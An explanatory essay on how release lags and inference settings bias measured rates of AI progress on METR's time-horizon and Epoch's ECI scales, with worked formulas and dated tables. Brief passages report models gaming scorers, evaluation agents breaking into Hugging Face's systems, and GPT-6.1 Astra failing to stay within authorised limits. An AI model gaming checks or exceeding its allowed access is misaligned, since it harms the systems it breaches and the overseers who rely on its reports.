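# How release lags and reasoning-effort settings bias measured rates of AI progress

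## How a rate of AI progress is measured

The rate of AI progress is an estimate of how fast the most capable AI models are improving. To estimate it, an analyst usually scores a number of models, plots each score against the model's release date, draws a line through the best scores and measures its slope. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, observe that large bets and policy discussions about AI infrastructure depend on this rate, and that researchers disagree wildly about it.

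Both the date and the score of a point on such a graph are less reliable than they look. The date is the day the model was released, but the developer had it for weeks or months before that. The score depends on how much computation the model could use while answering. Either error may or may not change the slope. To tell whether it does, one has to know how the slope is calculated.

Most of these models are large language models, which read and write text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. Training is the long computation that produces a model before its release. Inference is the computation that runs each time someone gives the finished model a question or task. For years models answered more or less immediately, so inference varied little. Reasoning models write out intermediate working before they answer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, dates the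 first of them to September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini. Settings partly determine how long this working can be, so one trained model can now have several scores.

### From scores to a slope

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, is the simplest measure of AI progress, but it fails over several years. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, which means the best models get nearly everything right and further improvement stops showing. A test hard enough to avoid this gives today's models a score near zero. The essay *a benchmark is a sensor* explains that a designer with 1,000 questions can either bunch them at one difficulty, to measure a narrow range of ability precisely, or spread them out, to measure a wide range with more noise. Measuring a long-run rate requires a scale that covers a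 wider range of ability, and the two best-known ones come from Epoch and from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California.

The analyst then has to choose which models count. Developers put out many small, cheap versions that nobody expects to be the best, and a line through all of them would describe the market and not the frontier. The usual remedy is to keep only the frontier records, the models that score strictly higher than every model dated before them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), a study of whether the trend has steepened, describes this as the default in earlier work by both organisations. A least-squares fit then finds the line

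score = level + slope × date

that lies closest to the records. The slope is the rate.

Dates are used only in these last steps, to pick out the records and draw the line. Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR's method does not use them when scoring a model. A wrong date therefore does not change any score, but it can still change the line's slope.

### METR's time horizon

METR scores models by their 50% time horizon, a measure introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

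METR first determines how long its tasks take people. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, asks them to work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks lacked usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. The AI model then attempts each task six times, inside a program that gives it tools, up to a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards METR looks for runs in which the model gamed the scorer, and checks that the token limit was high enough.

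Each attempt is a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve through them, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones. If t is the human time for a task and p the model's chance of completing it, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α and β differ from model to model. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is the t for which β log₂ t equals α, that is, 2^(α/β). At p = 0.8 the left side is log 4, about 1.39, and the horizon comes out shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). Take a made-up value of 0.7 for β: a model with a 50% horizon of four hours then has an 80% horizon of about one hour.

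A four-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model with a four-hour horizon can also have a chance of success well above or below 50% on a particular four-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

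Time horizons grow exponentially, so METR plots them on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. If the line rises by n doublings a year, the doubling time is 12/n months.

On this scale, errors can affect the slope much less than the individual points. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. Multiplying all horizons by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope. An error that varies along the line can change the slope. For example, METR may have had stronger humans on its harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler raises but that remains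 untested.

*Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) revised METR's earlier estimates for 14 models using a larger set of tasks. Most of the new values fell inside the old confidence intervals, but the estimates for older models moved down and those for newer models moved up, which made the trend steeper.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it computes from 41 benchmarks using item response theory. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes this as a family of statistical models that link a trait nobody can observe directly to the responses it produces. In an exam, the trait is a pupil's ability and the responses are answers to questions. In the ECI, AI models take the place of pupils and whole benchmarks take the place of questions.

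The core is again a logistic curve. For a model of ability θ on a benchmark of difficulty d, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

where k sets how sharply scores climb as ability grows. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets half marks. Nobody knows any θ, d or k beforehand. The fit estimates them all together, by looking for the values that best reproduce the scores models actually got.

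This works even if no model has been tested on every benchmark. Suppose one model has been tested only on an easy benchmark, a second only on a hard one, and a third on both. The third model's two scores indicate how much harder the hard benchmark is, which puts the other two models on a common scale. Epoch calls this stitching benchmarks together.

The fit does not determine where the scale starts or how big a unit is. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty, for example, leaves all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. Epoch AI calls an ECI value on its own an abstract number, and publishes curves that convert it to an expected score on each benchmark.

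Readers can redo the last steps by hand from Epoch's table of scores. It lists thirteen record scores among reasoning models, from o1-mini (136.6, on 12 September 2024) to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (162.5, on 9 June 2026). A least-squares line through all thirteen rises 14.2 points a year, which agrees with Epoch's published figure of 14. A straight line from the first record to the last rises 14.9 points a year.

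The list of records is somewhat sensitive to measurement error. Fable 5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, while the 90% interval around each score is about six points wide. Claude Opus 5 came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored 0.9 points lower, so it does not affect the line.

### The current rates

Most of the spread among published rates comes from the choice of period.

| Measure | Models covered | Rate |
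|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon (Kwa and colleagues) | 2019 to early 2025 | doubles in about 7 months (3.3 times a year) |
| 50% time horizon (METR) | 2019 to 2025 | doubles in about 196 days (3.6 times a year) |
| 50% time horizon (METR) | 2023 to 2025 | doubles in 131 days (6.9 times a year) |
| 50% time horizon (METR) | 2024 to 2025 | doubles in 89 days (17 times a year) |
| ECI, non-reasoning models (Epoch AI) | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points a year |
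| ECI, reasoning models (Epoch AI) | since September 2024 | 14 points a year |

The 89-day figure probably overstates the pace slightly. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable on its existing tasks. Those tasks included too few long ones that the best models still failed.

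METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but AI models lag behind on work that calls for judgment. For example, METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them useful. Newsroom America gives the doubling time in the original plot as four months, which is close to METR's figure for models since 2023 and much shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper, whose data went back to 2019.

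Anthropic also keeps a version of the index for its own models, the AECI, whose scores are not comparable with the public ones. METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (The Indian Express, 2026, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

### Why doublings do not convert into points

A doubling time cannot be converted into index points per year at a fixed rate. At Epoch's 14 points a year, one doubling corresponds to 3.4 points if METR's doubling time is 89 days, and to 5.0 points if it is 131 days. Neither comparison is quite fair, since the periods only partly overlap, and even if they matched, the two scales would still be built from different tasks. A horizon is measured in minutes of human work on one suite of mostly software tasks, while an ECI point is based on the gap between two particular models across dozens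 of benchmarks.

Equal steps in time horizon may also be unequal steps in ability. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely changes between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model line whose ability improved at a steady pace would double its horizon quickly in that flat stretch and then seem to slow down. Nguyen and Fithian still accept the exponential growth as an empirical fact about the plotted horizons.

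Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, extends this complaint to all measures of AI capability. He argues that none has a unit like the degree Celsius, which is the same difference in temperature anywhere on the scale. If he is right, "twice as fast" applies only to a particular scale. It can still be true and useful, as long as nobody applies the factor of two to another scale.

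Some people use ECI scores to extend METR's chart to models that METR has not measured. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's data on AI use inside the two companies, and finds that the extrapolations greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. Some of that gap must arise because real research is messier than METR's tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the error from converting ECI scores to task lengths.

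### From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Two models are enough to show how each kind of error affects a rate. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0 on the ECI. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Epoch scored it at 167. That is a gain of 17 points in 392 days, or about 15.8 points a year.

Suppose OpenAI already had a version of Astra with the same capability 60 days before the release. The 17-point gain would then have taken 332 days, a rate of about 18.7 points per year. Suppose instead that the date is unchanged, but Epoch had tested Astra with less inference compute and got a score 3 points lower. The gain would then be 14 points in 392 days, or about 13.0 points per year.

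Both changes apply only to Astra. If GPT-5 is also moved back by 60 days, the interval returns to 392 days and the rate to 15.8. A 3-point handicap on both models also cancels out.

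## The dates in a model's life and the gaps between them

The 60 days in that example were an assumption, because OpenAI has not published when Astra reached its released capability. Measuring the actual gap requires knowing when the capability first existed and when outsiders could first use it. Developers nearly always announce the release date, but they rarely announce when the capability first existed. Even they might struggle to identify that date, since a model changes throughout its training.

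### From training data to general release

A language model's history begins with its *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which its training data include little or no material. The developer pretrains the model on this data, a long and expensive stage in which the model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer then trains it to follow instructions, reason through problems and decline some requests. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The *end of pretraining* is a milestone, but the model may still lack much of the ability that later makes it worth releasing.

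Staff usually begin to use a model before the public does, and sometimes before its training has finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, gives an unusually exact date for this *first internal use*. Because Anthropic expected the model to be very capable, it spent 24 hours checking an early version for dangerous behaviour before making it widely available to staff on 24 February 2026. OpenAI introduced Astra to its staff in stages. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that could block internal use, then a period of restricted deployment, then broader availability as a coding agent. Either of the last two stages could count as first internal use, and the card's description of them includes no dates.

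*Outside testing* starts when the developer gives an independent group, such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), access to a version of the model. METR needs at least one to two weeks of calendar time for a time-horizon evaluation, so it cannot finish one before launch if it gets access only a few days ahead.

A *restricted release* opens the model to organisations the developer has picked, and a *general release* opens it to ordinary customers. The two can also differ in what the model will do. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a single set of weights, the numbers that training produces, under two names. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which passes risky requests about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus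 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. Its release date is a good date for its ability to write ordinary software but a misleading one for its ability to break into computers, because the release withheld that ability.

Even a general release can spread over several days or months. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a report by the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It notes that companies have sometimes launched a model later in the EU and UK than elsewhere, or never launched it there. Some customers also get access before the launch. Anthropic published feedback on Fable 5 from customers who had run their own tests before it launched, but did not give the date their access began.

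### Why no single date marks completion

The knowledge cutoff, which developers often publish, is a poor substitute for the development date because a developer can stop collecting data long before the model exists. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, but OpenAI finished pretraining the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Counting from the cutoff gives a lag of 18 months, the first 11 of which passed before pretraining was finished.

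A recent cutoff can still put an upper limit on a model's age at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September. Weights that reflect June's data cannot be older than June, so the finished model was at most three months old at release. The release lag could be longer, because Anthropic may have had an earlier version with older data and nearly the same ability.

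Developers commonly save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints or snapshots, and give different ones to different people. From early March until late June 2024, testers of GPT-4o worked with snapshots, although OpenAI released the model on 13 May. For Mythos 5, Anthropic ran its expert biology tests on an earlier snapshot without the usual safeguards and ran most other evaluations on the final snapshot.

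A model can also change while keeping the same public name. Epoch AI lists two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one from June 2024 with an ECI of 130.0 and one from October with 134.3. The four-point difference is more than half a year's progress at the pace of non-reasoning models, and a chart with only one date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would not show it. In August 2026, OpenAI similarly released new versions of two GPT-5.6 models under their existing names. It distinguishes the versions by month and kept the July ones running in some of its products.

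The development date partly avoids this problem because it is defined by capability rather than by a particular file. It is the day a version with roughly the released capability first existed inside the developer. Deciding what counts as "roughly" takes judgment, and because nobody publishes the date, first internal use has to serve as a proxy. For Mythos Preview, that proxy may be too early. Alexander Barry, a statistician who has worked with METR, points out that METR and AISI got their first results from an early checkpoint, which seems to have been notably less capable than the 7 April version. If the version that staff received on 24 February was similarly weak, the development date is later than that, and the true lag is shorter than the 42 days between first internal use and restricted release.

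### The documented cases

The table gives the dates that developers and testers have made public. A blank means no exact date is available, and "none" means the release did not happen.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | End of pretraining | First internal use | Outside testing from | Restricted release | General release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Sep 2021 | Aug 2022 | | | | 14 Mar 2023 |
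| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | | | | | | 20 Jun 2024 |
| o1-preview | | | | 3 Sep 2024 | | 12 Sep 2024 |
| GPT-5 | | | | 10 Jul 2025 | | 7 Aug 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | | | | 13 Nov 2025 | | 24 Nov 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | | | 24 Jan 2026 | | 5 Feb 2026 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | | | 24 Feb 2026 | | 7 Apr 2026 | none |
| GPT-5.5 | | | | 2 Apr 2026 | | 23 Apr 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 / Mythos 5 | | | | | 9 Jun 2026 | 9 Jun 2026 |
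| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | | | 26 Jun 2026 | 9 Jul 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 / Mythos 5.1 | Jun 2026 | | | | 1 Sep 2026 | 1 Sep 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | | | 3 Sep 2026 | days later |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | | | | | none | none |

Most of the testing dates come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Claude Opus 4.6 compiled the list from system cards and METR's reports, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The list includes only models with a published testing period, so it may not represent the industry. A testing date shows only that some version of the model existed by then. For example, OpenAI had some version of GPT-5 by 10 July 2025, but could have had it for months before.

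The column for first internal use has an entry in only one of thirteen rows, but internal use was much the same for the other developers and models. Anthropic mentions "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before its release, and METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol refers to incidents that OpenAI found by monitoring internal deployments. Neither case has a published starting date.

On 7 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding Astra back because of what it might be able to do. The restricted release came 27 days later. OpenAI therefore had a version of Astra capable enough to worry about at least 27 days before release, although it kept working on the model in the meantime. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT users access "in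 the coming days" after the first organisations had it.

### Have lags become longer?

AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose AI system speeds up its own research has a strong incentive to keep that system to itself, and that the public may never see some of the most important systems. A model that is good at attacking computers also needs safeguards before people outside the company can use it, and these take time to build.

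Commercial pressure, by contrast, favors early release. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that a frontier model earns back much of its training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay uses up part of that period. By this argument, a developer with a finished model wants to release it quickly unless it has a strong reason to wait. To justify a delay, the research advantage that AI Frontiers describes would have to be worth more than the lost sales.

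Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted in early 2025 that there was any trend towards longer periods of internal-only use. He thought the periods had stayed about the same or become shorter, but accepted that this might change. The evidence at the time was thin. GPT-4 had taken seven months from the end of pretraining to release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier. If he meant the version released in June 2024, the lag was two to five months, shorter than GPT-4's; if he meant the October version, it was six to nine months, about the same as GPT-4's. Both comparisons assume that Amodei was dating the end of pretraining, which he did not specify. If post-training had also finished by then, pretraining had ended earlier, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took longer than GPT-4 to go from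 the end of pretraining to release.

Testing dates can't show on their own whether release lags have shortened, because they also depend on when a developer calls in testers. A developer that calls them in later has a shorter testing period with the same lag. GPT-4o's outside testers started about ten weeks before its release. METR had nine days for o1-preview and four weeks for GPT-5, AISI had eleven days for Opus 4.5, and the biosecurity group SecureBio started on GPT-5.5 three weeks before launch. These later periods are all shorter than GPT-4o's, but after 2024 they go up and down without a clear direction.

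The spacing of releases offers a cruder check. Epoch AI's table shows OpenAI setting a new ECI record with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 Pro in April. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.5 Pro for seven months, as it held GPT-4 after pretraining, it would have had the model in September 2025, before it released any of the other three. It would then have had a queue of at least four models and sold the worse ones first while Google and Anthropic were close behind. The underlying pretraining may have been that old, but it seems very unlikely that OpenAI had a model with the released capability seven months before release. This is probably the best argument that lags were short for most models up to the spring of 2026.

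Mythos Preview then broke the pattern, at least for general release. Anthropic never offered it to the public, though the system card makes clear that the company's formal safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* describes Fable 5, launched less than three months later, as a public version of the same model, but Anthropic calls Fable 5 a new model. Either way, a Mythos-class model reached Anthropic's staff on 24 February and ordinary customers 105 days later. The wait might have been longer if Anthropic had wanted more precise safeguards. To launch sooner, it prioritized robustness and wide coverage and accepted that Fable 5 would refuse some harmless requests.

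### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's delays in the summer of 2026 had a different cause. In July, agents running one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI model host. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back larger RL runs, meant for future versions of Astra, until it had set stricter safety requirements, and restarted the main one on 28 August. It was still holding back some smaller runs at the start of September. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, but OpenAI now believed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems unaided, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release.

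A delay lengthens the lag between development and release only if it comes after the model has reached its final ability. If training stops for two weeks before that point, the development date comes two weeks later and the release date probably does too, so the lag stays the same. If the developer spends two weeks on safeguards once the model is ready, only the release date moves, and the lag grows by two weeks. OpenAI has not said how much of each kind of delay Astra had. The pause in RL runs for Astra's successors mostly delays development, which slows actual progress as well as the progress that outsiders can see.

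OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then cleared these workloads one at a time, which it says greatly hindered its research. For part of that period, OpenAI had a capable model that its own researchers could not fully use. By the definition above, the lag had already begun, even though the company was getting little benefit from its head start.

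The longest lags may be missing from any average, because they have not ended. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* also credits a model with a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but describes it only as one of the company's internal models. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the wait has started but not yet ended. An average over released models leaves them all out, so it understates how long developers hold on to their best work just when they are holding more of it back.

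### The same lag can hide more

A lag is a length of time. What people usually want to know is how much better the internal models are than the public ones, and that also depends on how fast the models are improving. For steady progress,

capability gap = rate of progress × release lag.

With a 60-day release lag, a developer's unreleased model is ahead of its public one by about 1 ECI point at the non-reasoning models' rate of 6 points a year, and by 2.3 points at the reasoning models' rate of 14 points a year. For time horizons, the gap is a ratio. The unreleased model's horizon is 1.24 times as long as the public model's if horizons double every 196 days, and 1.37 times as long if they double every 131 days.

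Lags can therefore shorten without the public being any less far behind. With GPT-4's seven-month lag and the slower rate of progress, the gap is 3.5 points. At the faster rate, a three-month lag is enough to produce the same gap. Greenblatt noted that if AI speeds up AI research, the difference between what companies have and what they sell could grow a lot even if delays stay the same. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, the decisive models are at work inside a company before the public gets anything comparable. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues against holding models back because such a gap would give society less chance to understand what the companies were building.

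Multiplying the lag by the average rate of progress gives only a rough estimate of the gap for a particular model. Capability inside a company jumps when a training run succeeds, so the gap between its internal and public models on a given day depends on whether a jump has just happened. In the week before the release of Mythos Preview, the gap was probably much larger than the 42-day average of about 1.6 ECI points.

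### Which models the trackers count

Anyone who charts AI progress has to decide whether to count a restricted release. METR and Epoch AI made different choices in at least one case, Mythos Preview.

METR publishes a time horizon "once a model is public" and it has an estimate it can stand behind. It added an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced the model and while only selected partners could use it. METR evidently counts a model as public once it is publicly known, or else it made an exception. The chart is also incomplete. When METR added Mythos Preview, it had no horizons for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3, all of which anyone could use, and it warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models.

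Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, with data up to 1 September 2026, does not include Mythos Preview. The accompanying method counts every model that was the best when it was released, but does not define "release". The table's dates suggest that it means general release. The table dates GPT-5.6 Sol to 9 July, although R&D World reported that OpenAI had opened the model to "trusted partners" on 26 June. OpenAI also published a system card for that limited preview. Another possible explanation for Mythos Preview's absence is that Epoch needs scores on several benchmarks before it can place a model, and few outsiders could run them on Mythos Preview.

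The choice of date for GPT-5.6 Sol has no effect on Epoch's line, because the model scored 161.1 and Fable 5 had already reached 162.5 on 9 June. It matters more for a model that would have set a record. If the chart omits Mythos Preview, Anthropic's advance that spring appears only in June, under another name. Including Mythos Preview at 7 April moves the advance two months earlier, and the effect on the slope depends on how the other models' dates were chosen.

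Comparing one model's release date with another's first internal use distorts the gap between them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Its staff first used Mythos Preview 19 days later, on 24 February, and the restricted release of Mythos Preview came 61 days after the release of Opus 4.6. An analyst who uses 5 February for Opus 4.6 and 24 February for Mythos Preview therefore treats two months of progress as less than three weeks. Anthropic's staff presumably had Opus 4.6 before its release too, so a fair comparison needs the date they first used it, which Anthropic has not published.

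## When a release lag changes the measured rate

Most charts date every model by its release, which avoids mixing the two kinds of date. This makes every date too late, but it changes the slope only if the lag differs between models.

### Constant and changing lags

Let d be the month in which a developer first has a given capability, and suppose the score grows at a steady rate b:

score = a + b × d

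The developer releases each model after a lag L. Suppose the lag starts at L₀ and changes by L' months for every month of development. The release month r is then

r = d + L = L₀ + (1 + L') × d

Solving this for d and substituting it into the first line gives

score = a + b × (r − L₀) / (1 + L')

A chart of scores against release dates therefore has a slope of b / (1 + L'). Doubling time is inversely proportional to slope, so the measured doubling time is the true one multiplied by (1 + L').

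With a constant lag, L' is zero and the measured rate equals the true rate. L₀ only shifts the line to the right, so the chart understates what developers have today. If lags shrink, models are released closer together than they were built, and progress looks faster than it is; if lags grow, it looks slower.

Four months is a realistic true doubling time. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's results, estimates 4.3 months, with a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1. If the true doubling time is four months and the lag shrinks from 8 months to 2 over 24 months of development, L' is −6/24, or −0.25, and the measured doubling time is 3 months. The developer achieves six doublings in those 24 months, but the first model comes out in month 8 and the last in month 26, so the public sees six doublings in 18 months, or one every 3 months.

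If the lag instead grows from 2 months to 8 over 12 months of development, L' is 0.5. The developer achieves three doublings in those 12 months, but the public sees them between month 2 and month 20, again a span of 18 months, so the measured doubling time is 6 months. Two charts that each cover 18 months can therefore show doubling times of 3 and 6 months even though the true pace is the same.

A steadily shrinking lag makes the line on a logarithmic chart steeper but keeps it straight, so growth still looks exponential. The line bends only if L' changes, for instance if lags hold steady for years and then start to fall. *AI 2027* had counted the gap between public and internal models as a reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth, but dropped the argument after *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* challenged it. A bend caused by lags would be hard to tell from a real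 acceleration, since the reanalysis of METR's results found that four differently shaped curves fit them about equally well.

A developer that starts with an eight-month release lag can make its progress look faster by shortening the lag, but only until it reaches zero. Lags have no upper limit, and future lags may well grow. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. Participants said that commercial pressure, leaks and a culture of boasting work against keeping models internal. If lags do grow, charts based on release dates will understate progress.

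### Which event counts as the release

The choice of which event counts as a model's release can shift its date just as a lag does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* uses the day the developer first publicly announced the model. Another analyst might use the day customers could first use the model or download its weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The release date also depends on the country. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* finds that Claude 3 Opus's web app reached the EU 71 days late, at a time when the model ranked highest on the ECI. These conventions give nearly the same slope if the gaps between their dates are the same for every model, but the slopes can differ if one model has an unusual gap.

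OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) puts the doubling time on METR's tasks at about 135 days in 2025, against 185 days in 2024. According to a footnote, these figures use public release dates, so o3 counts towards 2025. The post also says that the faster progress in 2025 could be a one-time bump at o3, with progress since then close to the historical average. If the announced version was about as capable as the released one, dating o3 by its announcement would move the bump into 2024 and could change which year looks faster.

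### Why short windows are fragile

For two models, the general result reduces to

slope = score gain / (development gap + change in lag)

where the change in lag is the later model's lag minus the earlier model's. What matters is how large that change is compared with the development gap. The table shows the measured doubling time, in months, when the true one is four months and the lag changes by two.

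| Development time covered | Lag shrinks by 2 months | Lag stays constant | Lag grows by 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 24 months | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 72 months | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 |

Changes in release lag therefore have a fairly small effect on METR's long series. The current version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives a doubling time of 207 days over about six years, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If lags had shrunk over that period by seven months, the time between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release, the true doubling time would be about 227 days. If they had grown by that much, it would be about 187 days. Both values are inside METR's interval. The long-run estimate also stayed the same, at 196 days, when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced the task suite for models from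 2023 onwards and kept the old estimates for earlier ones.

The same paper finds a doubling time of 143 days from 2024's models alone. A two-month change in the release lag over that year could put the true value anywhere from 119 to 167 days. Separately, METR already had low confidence in the recent trend because it had only seven frontier models from 2024 and 2025 to fit.

Changing lags can't explain most of the difference between the measured rates for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models in Epoch's data gained 25.9 points in 21 months, from o1-mini to Fable 5. If the true pace was still the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models and a falling lag produced the rest, development would have taken 52 months. By the formula, the lag would then have shrunk by 31 months, and OpenAI would have had a model as good as o1-mini by about February 2022. That is not credible, because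 OpenAI didn't finish pretraining GPT-4 until six months later.

A one-time change in release lag is a more plausible explanation for a sudden jump than for a faster trend. If developers cut their lags from seven months to two, five months of progress reach the public at once, which is 2.5 ECI points at a rate of 6 points a year. A single line fitted to the whole series is then too steep, but separate lines fitted before and after the jump both have the right slope. Epoch AI found both a one-off jump between non-reasoning and reasoning models and a faster trend. A cut in lags could have contributed to the jump without contributing much to the trend.

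### Random lags

Real lags also vary from model to model for no systematic reason, such as a holiday or a bug found in the last week of testing. This scatters the points horizontally. One might expect the scatter to leave the slope right on average, but a least-squares line treats the dates as exact, and errors in them flatten it. If the lags are unrelated to the development dates, the measured slope is on average about

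b × (variance of development dates) / (variance of development dates + variance of lags)

If release lags have a standard deviation of 1.5 months and a developer spaces its models evenly, a true doubling time of four months is measured as about 4.8 months when the series covers one year, 4.2 when it covers two, and 4.0 when it covers six. Keeping only the frontier records changes these figures somewhat. A model that its developer holds for too long may come out after a better one and set no record, so the longest lags drop out of the data.

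Comparing only two models does not average out the variation in their release lags. If each lag has a standard deviation of 1.5 months and the two are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 2.1 months. Two models released two months apart could easily have been finished at the same time, or four months apart.

### When the lead changes hands

A frontier line usually combines several developers, whose release lags may differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, finds that the ten best models are within about 0.2 capability units of each other, while the frontier improves by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, the first and tenth models are four or five months of progress apart. A difference of a few months between two developers' lags can therefore determine which of them holds the record.

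Suppose that the best model inside any company improves by one point a month. Company Q always releases its models after two months, and company S after six. Q has the best internal model up to month 12, and S has it from month 13 on. Q's last leading model comes out in month 14 and S's first in month 19, so the best public model doesn't improve in between. The public sees 24 months of progress spread over 28 months, so the measured rate is 10.3 points a year when the true rate is 12.

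Now suppose the lead passes from S to Q instead. In month 14, S's model from month 8 holds the public record. In month 15, Q releases its model from month 13, and the record rises five points in one month. S's models from months 9 to 12 come out too late to set a record. The same 24-point gain now appears over 20 months, a rate of 14.4 points a year.

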